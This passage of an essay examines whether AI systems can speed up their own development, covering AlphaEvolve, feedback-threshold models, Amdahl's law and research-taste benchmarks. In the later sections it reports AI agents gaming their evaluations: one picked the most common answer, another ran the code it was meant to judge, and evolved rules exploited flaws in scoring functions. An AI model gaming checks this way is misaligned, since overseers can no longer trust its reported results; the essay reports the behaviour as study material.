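4. The scoring function runs the new version, which goes into the database with its score.

The loop may run for thousands of proposals. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares it to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations and the scoring function as the measure of fitness. The big difference from evolution's blind mutation is that the model takes Ashby's shortcut from past experience. It was trained on a great deal of code, so it can predict roughly which changes are worth trying.

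Selection still improves on what the model can do alone. When Novikov and colleagues showed the model only the original program each time, so that it could not build on earlier successes, the results were clearly worse on both of the mathematical problems they tried. The language models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, which are no longer considered strong.

Google used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, including the rule that assigns work to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which then go to waste. People framed this as a problem of packing work by both processing and memory, and supplied the existing rule as a starting point. They also supplied a simulator, built from records of past workloads, to score new rules. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.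 A bad formula could have done little harm, because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already selected as suitable.

In another, more directly recursive job, AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to speed up Gemini's own training. Training involves multiplying enormous grids of numbers, which a chip has to cut into smaller pieces. Engineers wrote the multiplication code and had AlphaEvolve search for a rule for choosing the piece sizes, scoring candidates by running time on real TPUs. The resulting rule made this code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall gain is smaller because this code accounts for only about a twentieth of the training time, a typical case of Amdahl's law on speeding up one part of a process.

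AlphaEvolve also saved the engineers' own time. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning such code had taken several months of dedicated work and now took days. (The company's announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks, so the saving is probably a rough estimate.)

Not everything AlphaEvolve found was strictly a contribution. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and Google put the change into the chip. But the ordinary design software caught the same problem later, so the chip would have come out much the same without AlphaEvolve.

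A saving of 1% matters because AI mostly advances through small gains. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, largely through many small changes that add up. Tripling efficiency takes about 110 separate gains of 1%, so a tool that finds one of them has done about a hundredth of the field's work for the year, and a team that runs it every week will find more. Novikov and colleagues called AlphaEvolve's gains moderate and said that each cycle from one version to a better one took months. By May 2026, though, Google was routinely using AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory in two days, where earlier efforts had taken people months.

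People do more of this work than the short list of inputs suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts used AlphaEvolve. A scoring function takes only a few lines to write, but the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions, because they often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the results.

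### Models of gradual automation

Chip layout and AlphaEvolve are single steps. Several writers have tried to model what happens as machines take over one step after another.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines the whole economy as a long row of jobs, each of which a person or a computer can do. People's advantage over computers varies from job to job. If an hour of a person's time costs $20 and a unit of computing costs $1, employers will use computers for every job in which a person does less than 20 units' worth of work an hour. If the price of computing falls to 50 cents a unit, the limit rises to 40 units, and computers take over the jobs in between. The price falls gradually, so there is "no special date" on which machine intelligence arrives.

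The jobs in Hanson's model also complement one another, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. As long as computers do only a few jobs, they raise the value of the people who do the rest. In an AI laboratory, cheap programming would make a researcher with good ideas about what to program more valuable, at least for a time.

In Hanson's model, economic growth could speed up greatly before machines can do everything. In a simplified version, the economy doubles every 16 years without intelligent machines, and every 18 months once they can do any job. If people keep some jobs, so that human labour's share falls from 25% to 5% instead of to zero, the economy still doubles every 27 months.

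However, in most of these calculations computers get cheaper on a fixed schedule, whatever the existing computers do. The calculations therefore cover weak machines that do useful work, but not weak machines that help to build better ones. Hanson tried one variation in which technology improves with experience of production. In that version, a fall in the human share from 25% to 24.1% cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, whereas on the fixed schedule it cuts it only to 14 years. At 24%, steady growth is no longer possible and growth keeps accelerating. This shows that a slight increase in what machines do can greatly speed up growth if their work feeds back into better machines. It is not a forecast, because Hanson's chosen values put the economy close to the point where growth keeps accelerating.

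Ajeya Cotra applied the same idea to AI research itself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Researchers were already handing small tasks to language models, and one put off coding until ChatGPT came back from a six-hour outage. Cotra thought it too all-or-nothing to assume, as people usually do, that humans will do all the research until they build a superintelligence, which will then do all of it.

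Cotra expected this to continue in rounds. Researchers delegate whatever they usefully can to the current models, which makes the next generation a little easier to build. That generation can do harder tasks, so researchers delegate more to it, and it helps more in building the generation after it. If nothing fundamental gets in the way, machines eventually do all the work. Cotra's evidence was anecdotal at the time, but AI companies have since begun to measure the speed-up in their own research.

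Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson turned this picture into a mathematical model in 2023. He measured the speed of the transition by the time between AI that could do a fifth of people's mental work and AI that could do all of it. This period begins while machines are still weak, so the measure can reflect their help.

A toy example with invented numbers shows why help from weaker machines matters. Suppose that people working alone would need 16 years to get from machines that can do a fifth of the research to machines that can do all of it, or four years for each further fifth. Suppose also that the work machines take over no longer takes any time. When machines do a fifth of the research, people have only four fifths left to do, so research goes 1.25 times as fast.

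| Share of research done by machines | Pace of research | Years to automate the next fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 3.2 |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 2.4 |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5 times | 0.8 |

The whole process takes 8 years, instead of the 16 it would take if machines contributed nothing until they could do everything. Weak machines therefore contribute from the start, but not very much at first, since the first two steps account for only 2.4 of the 8 years saved. The example also favors them by assuming that every step is equally hard and that machines' work needs no checking.

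### Whether the parts add up

Even if weaker machines can help with parts of the design, they may never be able to do all of it. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve both worked on problems that people had already turned into a search with a score, and even many copies of AlphaEvolve would still need someone to write the scoring functions. Choosing the problem and the score may be a different kind of task, in which case no number of faster searches would accomplish it.

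There is some evidence that these systems still need people to redesign their search. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of systems that evolve rules against a scoring function, warns that the rules can fit that function too closely and so do worse in real use. In several studies, the system exploited flaws in the score or stopped improving until a person noticed and changed what it was allowed to vary.

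Redwood's AI system did many steps that chip designers used to do themselves, which is a reason to doubt that the division between human and machine work is fixed. But people still supplied the specification, and the fact that a machine can take over some steps doesn't show that it can take over all of them.

This is a good objection to the claim that weak machines will eventually design a successor alone, but not to the claim that they contribute. No number of sewing machines will measure a customer or choose the cloth, but a tailor who uses one finishes the suit sooner. Similarly, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, whether or not it could have decided to train Gemini.

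If machines can do parts of the design work but never all of it, progress will probably plateau, with the machines still useful and people still choosing the goals. The plateau could last a long time, but people trying to get past it would have cheaper computing and more free time than without the machines.

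## The case that feedback matters, not the level of intelligence

Progress could still be fast, and even speed up, during a plateau of this kind. People and useful machines might together make each generation of machines a bigger improvement than the last, although neither could alone. On the third view, self-improvement becomes self-sustaining once the whole loop of people, machines and computing returns more than it loses, however intelligent the machines are at that point.

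### A pile of uranium bricks

The usual comparison is with a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky uses the first artificial one, which took place in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in December 1942.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms while others escape. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. If k is 0.9, one neutron leads on average to 0.9 more, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of ten including the first. If k is 0.99, the total is a hundred. So when k is below 1, a uranium pile multiplies whatever neutrons it gets, sometimes many times over, and then the level settles, but when k is above 1 the level keeps rising.

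The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that once his nuclear pile reached 57 layers of bricks, each neutron would lead to more than one new neutron on average. His team held the reaction back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and then drew one rod out in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and levelled off. At the last stage it kept doubling every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The bricks in the 57th layer were much like the others, but adding them made a neutron more likely to hit another atom before it left the pile.

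On the third view, AI research works in a similar way. A more intelligent machine may raise the feedback factor above 1, but so may faster testing or anything else that lets more of each gain feed into the next. Yudkowsky offers the pile only as an illustration. Unlike uranium, an intelligent machine may find a way around whatever is holding it back.

### How little intelligence might be enough

Yudkowsky also asked how intelligent a machine must be to set off an intelligence explosion. He thought Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough, but far more intelligent than necessary.

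He argued from two known combinations of intelligence and search. Evolution tried something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before it produced human beings. Human engineers are much more intelligent and try far fewer designs, and after about sixty years of work on AI they had not started an intelligence explosion. Many other combinations lie between these two. A machine might make poorer improvements than a human computer scientist but many more of them, while searching much more efficiently than evolution. It could also use each improvement immediately in its next search. Evolution never had that advantage, because *Homo erectus* did not help design *Homo sapiens*.

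But perhaps a weak machine can't help design a better one. Mice would presumably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, doesn't keep getting more powerful when someone runs it on itself repeatedly. If AI is like this, people have to make the improvements until the machine can do computer science about as well as they can.

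Yudkowsky's upper limit on the intelligence needed for an explosion was a machine as good at computer science as John von Neumann, but much faster and able to explore many ideas in parallel. He reasoned that if this machine couldn't build anything better than itself, people couldn't either. His best guess was that an explosion would need much more than an improved compiler and significantly less than this machine, though he said the guess was based mostly on ignorance. Even the upper limit is well short of Good's definition.

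This answer still depends on ability, though Yudkowsky lets a large amount of searching make up for some lack of it. He was thinking mainly of a machine that improves itself. The example of the mice likewise works because nobody is helping them. In a laboratory people do help, so the loop has to include them.

### The recursive reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, treats the AI models, the researchers, the computers and the procedures for testing and releasing new models as one system. Burtsev borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of people each patient infects. He uses it to describe how large a further gain each gain in research ability produces.

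Burtsev measures research ability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, so ability rises as the tasks get cheaper. Three quantities then decide what happens after a small gain:

- a is the gain in research productivity from better AI, if nothing gets in the way.
- χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives the development process and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
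- σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

Suppose that ability rises by a small amount d. The better AI would raise research productivity by the fraction a × d, but only χ × a × d survives. Meanwhile some of the easier improvements are now gone, which lowers productivity by σ × d. The gain outweighs the loss when χ × a is greater than σ. The recursive reproduction number is the ratio of the two:

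R = χa / σ

When R is above 1, gains compound from one development cycle to the next. When it is below 1, they fade.

For illustration, let χ be 0.5, a be 3 and σ be 2. If ability rises by 0.01, better AI would make research 3% more productive, but half of that gain is lost, leaving 1.5%. Research also gets 2% harder. R is therefore 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75, so each gain leads to another three quarters as large. The third gain is about 56% as large as the first, and later gains keep shrinking toward zero.

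Now suppose the laboratory improves its tests and clears the backlog of AI-written code awaiting review, so χ rises to 0.8. The surviving gain is now 2.4%, against the same 2% of extra difficulty, so R is 1.2. The loop has passed the feedback threshold, although the AI models are no more intelligent than before. Later the good ideas start to run out and σ rises to 4, so R falls to 0.6. The machines are by then more capable than ever, but their gains no longer compound. A scientific breakthrough could lower σ again and start another episode.

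χ is not a measure of how independently the machines work. People can stay closely involved while χ is high, provided that they check and use the machines' results efficiently. A fully automated process can have a low χ if most of what it produces fails its tests. χ may also fall as a laboratory does more, because people have only so much time for reviewing. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, makes an argument of this kind in plain language. It accepts that AI models will become central to building AI, but predicts that more agents and more computing will bring "more loss and repetition", so that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

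Burtsev also ran simulations with two milestones, broad competence across a range of tasks and a much higher level of ability. He chose the settings so that the first milestone would take 24 years to reach without any feedback, then varied only the parameter a.

| Gain from better AI (a) | Is R ever above 1? | Years to broad competence | Years to much higher ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 24.0 | 96.0 |
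| 0.5 | No | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | Briefly, and only just | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | Yes | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | Yes | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the values of a to show a range of outcomes. Nobody has measured a, so the results are not forecasts. In the second row's simulation, R never gets above about 0.2, yet the machines' help brings the second milestone forward by 22 years. Machines can save people a great deal of time without reaching the feedback threshold, where gains start to compound.

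### Speed and delay

A laboratory with R above 1 need not be the one making the fastest progress. If a laboratory doubles the pace of its research, better AI feeds back into the work twice as fast, but the easy discoveries also run out twice as fast, so R stays the same.

A rich company could make rapid progress with R at 0.3 by hiring more people and buying more computers. A smaller one with R at 1.05 could look ordinary from outside, because its gains compound slowly at first. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether R is above 1, even when test scores are rising steeply.

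R also leaves out the delay between a gain in ability and its return as better research. The delay doesn't affect whether gains compound, but it does affect how quickly. Burtsev shows that, however fast the research goes, compounding gains cannot grow at a rate above

ln R / delay

where ln is the natural logarithm. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the gains take at least 1.9 years to double. If the delay is one month, they could double in just under four months.

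Fermi's pile was slow for a similar reason. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without them k would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the other neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines models of self-improvement in which ability rises to infinity by a definite date. For example, if the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and researchers running on the faster computers then need one year, six months and so on, they finish infinitely many doublings within four years. This works only if the time for each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential,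 but it could not become infinite. According to the paper, rounds are highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short, because training new models and manufacturing new chips take time.

### When laboratories learn from one another

Laboratories hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and use much of the same software. An improvement at one laboratory can therefore raise productivity at another, and some of the benefit may return to the first.

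Suppose that each unit of gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 units at the same laboratory and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory would be below the feedback threshold of 1 if it worked alone. But if one of them gains 1 unit, in the next round it gains 0.7 and the other gains 0.4, for a total of 1.1, and the round after that brings a total of 1.21. Their joint reproduction number is 1.1, so gains compound across the pair. A laboratory that looked only at its own loop would conclude that it was safely below the threshold.

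The exchange has to go both ways. If the second laboratory learned from the first but gave nothing back, the joint number would stay at 0.7, because neither laboratory's gains would return to it through the other.

Burtsev compared a group of secretive laboratories with a more open group. The leading secretive laboratory had a reproduction number of exactly 1 and a short delay. The open laboratories all had reproduction numbers below 1, put in 20% less effort and had a longer delay, but they shared a lot. The open group went from broad competence to much higher ability in 2.8 years, while the secretive group took 6.1. The numbers are again invented, but the comparison shows that sharing can matter more than the strength of any single laboratory.

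Nobody knows how much AI projects will share their discoveries. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of the rest, mainly because he thought the returns to self-improvement would be very large. If a discovery gives its owner a big lead within days, nobody else has time to find it and the owner has little reason to sell it. But he conceded that chess programs had improved faster once their developers published the code, and this had moved him somewhat towards the opposite view.

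Companies in 2026 behave as though their discoveries would help competitors. Salvaggio reports that when METR estimated how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might help other companies. This secrecy limits what laboratories learn from each other, although staff who change jobs take a lot of knowledge with them.

### An economic version of the condition

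Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition for when AI would keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, computing or other outside inputs. They also try to put real numbers into the condition.

Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

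1. The first is how much more efficient AI algorithms become when research effort grows by 1%, allowing for the fact that new ideas get harder to find. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing to reach the same ability.
2. The second is how much research effort grows when AI gets better.
3. The third is how much better AI gets when algorithms become more efficient.

If the product is above 1, a gain in efficiency leads to a larger gain on the next pass through the loop. This is close to Burtsev's condition, with the growing difficulty of research included in the first elasticity.

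Two of the three elasticities have rough estimates. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first elasticity at 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale.

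They have almost no evidence for the second, so they calculate how large it must be. For the loop to sustain itself, the 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% for each full point, an elasticity of 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing the older model with the newer one made its research 15% more productive.

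Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent and studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. The index has since risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff have reported in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. Even if the survey is right, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, short of the 15% required. At 15% per point, the staff would now be roughly ten times as productive.

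The survey is probably too optimistic, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Thomas Kwa gives a more cautious estimate in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argues that this implies individual productivity more than doubled. An exact doubling over the same 16 points would be a gain of only about 4% per point. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), uses the same model to conclude that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By the arithmetic above, that would mean staff had become only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

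Another reason to think 9% is too high is that research needs computing for experiments as well as people's time. Making people four times as productive therefore doesn't produce four times as much research.

But Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticity to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could hardly have helped them. Another of their formulas suggests that the elasticity rises as laboratories hand more of their research to machines. On rough estimates, making a model one point better is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. One more point therefore adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort if running AI models takes up a tenth of the research budget, but 7.5% to 15% if it takes up half. Laboratories seem to be handing over research quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that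 the share of its research computing used for internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

It could also fall again, perhaps because computing for experiments runs short. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and two versions of their model gave divergent answers.

Cunningham and colleagues add a feedback loop through the economy. A useful model earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next model better. The model doesn't have to do any AI research. A machine that could only answer customers' letters would help to build its successor if it earned enough. So far the loop depends largely on expected earnings, because investors provide more of the laboratories' money than customers do.

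### How far the numbers can be trusted

No one has directly estimated any of Burtsev's three quantities. Estimating a would require measuring how much a better model changes the productivity of later research, not just how well the model does on tests. Estimating χ would require tracing how many of a model's useful results end up in the next system. Estimating σ may be hardest, because it is difficult to tell whether ideas have become harder to find or research has become worse.

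The economic version is easier to put numbers into, but its result depends heavily on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the first elasticity is about 2.1, and the loop needs only 7% per point. The optimistic figure of 9% would then sustain it, but the 4% that goes with a twofold gain would not. So the conclusion that self-improvement isn't yet self-sustaining is plausible but not firm. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

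Laboratories could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheap survey of managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

Another weakness is that both models put ability on a single scale, and the choice of scale can change how progress looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale has little effect on the economic condition. If the index had twice as many points, each would contribute half as much to research, but the same gain in efficiency would bring twice as many points.

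The abilities the scale measures matter more. A score based mostly on programming could rise a long way without the machines getting any better at choosing experiments, and the benefit to research would then be smaller than one would expect from the score. Burtsev acknowledges that his scale isn't a universal measure of intelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues deal with part of this by separating narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Of the two, only narrow ability affects whether algorithms keep improving faster and faster. The loop could therefore sustain itself while the machines were still well below human level at most other things. The gains might also stay narrow, with machines getting better and better at tuning algorithms but hardly any better at other work.

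Narrow loops may not last either. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, machines can at most double that speed. Progress would come in spurts, each ending when the parts that machines can improve no longer limited overall progress.

### An ability threshold in another form

The strength of the feedback partly depends on how able the machines are, so there could still be an ability threshold, acting through χ or a. Burtsev's simulations make a similar assumption, with χ depending only on ability, along an S-shaped curve that starts at 0.5 for present machines and rises towards 1. With his usual setting, χ reaches 0.9 about a fifth of the way from present ability to the limit of current methods. If the curve were ten times as steep, χ would reach 0.9 only a fiftieth of the way along, which from outside would look exactly like machines crossing a threshold of intelligence.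 If the curve were a fifth as steep as usual, R in the example above would never rise past its starting value of 0.75.

A steep rise is plausible if the missing ability is research taste. If people have to check every experiment a machine proposes, a faster machine mostly makes the queue longer, and χ stays low. Once a machine could judge its own proposals as well as the staff can, the queue would disappear and χ might jump. Yudkowsky's mice are a similar case for a, which would stay near zero until the machines understood enough computer science to be useful.

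Even so, this claim is weaker than the original. The level of ability at which R passes 1 would differ between laboratories. In Burtsev's simulations, R passes 1 about a tenth of the way to the limit if a is 3, but it is already 1.5 at present ability if a is 6. A laboratory could also raise χ without waiting for better machines, by hiring more reviewers or building better tests. And if only χ jumps, machines below the ability level where it jumps still contribute.

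Measuring successive models could show whether such a jump happens. If one new model added 3% to research effort per index point and the next added 20%, while the laboratory's staff, tests and computing stayed the same, that would be good evidence for a threshold of ability. The 9% figure can't confirm a jump or rule one out, because it is an average over 16 points.

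## Whether the tasks machines cannot do hold back the rest

Someone who believes in an ability threshold can accept that machines might do nine tenths of AI research and still expect little to come of it, because if the last tenth needs a person, the whole project has to wait for that person. Someone who thinks weaker machines contribute from the start would reply that the person no longer has to do the other nine tenths. Part of this disagreement is about how much time that saves, which is a matter of arithmetic.

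### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines do 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if the machines did their part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so speeding up that 90% can't make the whole project more than 10 times as fast.

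| Share of the work machines do | Overall speed-up if they work ten times as fast | Limit, however fast they work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Making machines even faster would speed up the work very little when they do half of it, but a lot when they do 99% of it, because their share then takes up most of the time.

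Anthropic's staff already produce so much code with AI that human review of it has become a bottleneck, and they have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. One remedy is for machines to review code too. When the company examined past failures of its website claude.ai, it found that an automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if its models never acquired good research taste. People would spend most of their time on the few percent of the work that sets the direction, so each person would steer far more work. Amdahl's law limits this gain. If setting the direction stays at 5% of the work, the speed-up can approach 20-fold but never exceed it, however good the models become at everything else. The gains can keep compounding only if that share keeps shrinking.

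### When people change jobs and machines catch up

Research can reach the limit of 10 only if people move to the work that is left. Suppose ten people in a laboratory choose experiments and ninety carry them out, all of them fully busy, and machines then take over the work of the ninety. If the ninety can choose experiments as well as the ten, the laboratory can choose ten times as many, and its research goes ten times as fast. If none of them can, the laboratory chooses as many as before and its research goes no faster, though its wage bill falls.

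In another way the limit may be too low, because extra machine work can sometimes replace human work. If machines run fifty cheap pilot studies, a person may need less judgement to pick the best idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this. Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do, and let e measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. Then research output can't exceed what people would produce alone by more than a factor of

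(1/h)^(1/(1 − e))

If e is 0, the limit is Amdahl's, which is 10 when h is 10%. With the same h, the limit is 100 if e is 0.5 and about 370 if e is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Values of e like this one are based partly on how machinery replaces labour across whole economies, and AI research may be different.

Getting near the limit takes an enormous amount of machine work. With e at 0.5 and h at 10%, machines that can do ten times the work of the human staff raise research output about 11-fold. The increase is 55-fold if they can do a hundred times the staff's work, and 93-fold if they can do a thousand times.

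If there are too few machines, the share of tasks they can do hardly matters. Suppose machines can do 90% of the tasks, but the laboratory has only enough computing for three times as much work as its staff can do. The machines can't keep up with all the tasks they are able to do, so staff do some of those tasks too. Total output is four times what the staff would produce alone, and it would still be four times if machines could do 99% of the tasks.

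Machines can also learn to do the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimates how quickly using METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, although only about half of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets machines do about 60% of the work that still requires people. If people started with 10% of the work, they would have 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. Amdahl's limit on the speedup would rise from 10 times to 25 and then to about 60.

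In this model, machines never do quite all of the research, but progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if the share only humans can do shrinks fast enough and the work machines do per chip grows fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The 49% reflects the spread of published estimates and is not a probability. Only the work per chip grew too slowly in 37% of simulations, only the human share shrank too slowly in 7%, and neither condition held in the other 7%. The tasks machines can't do were therefore an obstacle less often than slow growth in work per chip.

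But time horizons rank tasks by length, and a short task may be harder for a machine than a long one. An experienced researcher might need ten minutes to decide which of two experiments to run. A machine that can finish a month-long programming job might still get that decision wrong, and its time horizon could double several more times without making it better at such decisions.

### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

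Economists often model research by adding up everybody's effort, so that enough weak researchers always equal a good one. Tadepalli points out that this, oddly, implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Hall similarly doubted that speed could make up for limited ability in a machine with an IQ of 100. In Tadepalli's own model, extra students help only with tasks they can do, but within each of those tasks, enough weak attempts still count for as much as a good one.

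Copies of an AI researcher will partly duplicate one another's work. Economists allow for this by raising research effort to a power, λ (lambda), which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress only 10 times as fast, and if it is 0.75, about 32 times as fast. Nobody knows the value of λ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu include it in their model but leave estimating it for later.

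Extra speed helps more than extra copies when each experiment builds on the last. Ten cooks who each bake one cake at once learn less than one cook who bakes ten in a row and adjusts the recipe each time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes the same point about chips. A longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a small group of AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker model that is often wrong. In the main version, both models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A score of 0 means that the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned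 from the correct answers.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000.

The agents did best when each began with a different suggestion, even a vague one such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on the same few ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. This lends some support to Hall's view that a research community needs members with different biases.

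Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Some of the agents' successes support this, because they came in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail and that a researcher who trusted that expectation would not have tried.

However, the conditions strongly favoured running many experiments. People had chosen a problem with a single objective score, each training run took less than two hours, and the agents could check their score as often as they liked. The agents also had 800 hours, while the two researchers had about 112 between them, assuming eight-hour days.

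The agents also cheated. In a version with mathematics problems, one ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer because it was usually correct. In a coding version, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, one just ran the program. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had to check the agents' work to catch them.

The methods did not always work in other settings either. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up this trial badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own preferences.

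So trying many ideas can make up for a lack of taste in choosing them, as Ashby's argument implied, but only if there is a quick test that the agents can't cheat. Anthropic expects designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in AI safety research, in place of coming up with ideas.

### Research taste

If the lack of one human skill holds back everything else, research taste is the obvious candidate. It's hard to measure because a researcher with excellent taste who programs poorly may get worse results than an excellent programmer with poor taste.

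Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by splitting the work in two. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the results. The researcher then chooses the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

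The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. In it, the researcher has a pool of raw web text in nine languages, full of spam and cookie notices, and must select about a tenth of it to train a small language model. The better the model predicts clean text, the higher the score.

For comparison, 24 human experts worked on the same tasks with the same coding agent and computing budget. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt at each became the standard. A model's score is roughly the computing the expert needed to reach a result divided by the computing the model needed. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model scores 2.

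Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, though this figure is rough because there were so few tasks (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

But models have mostly become faster at matching the experts. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The experts were also better at knowing which results to trust. The best of them first measured how much the score varied by chance between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

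Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most followed a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed one of the parts, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. This doesn't show that machines can't invent, because none of the experts' submissions contained a new part either, and the tasks may not have needed one.

The tasks suit machines in other ways, especially because each comes with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was measured against had seen the scoring method. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving.

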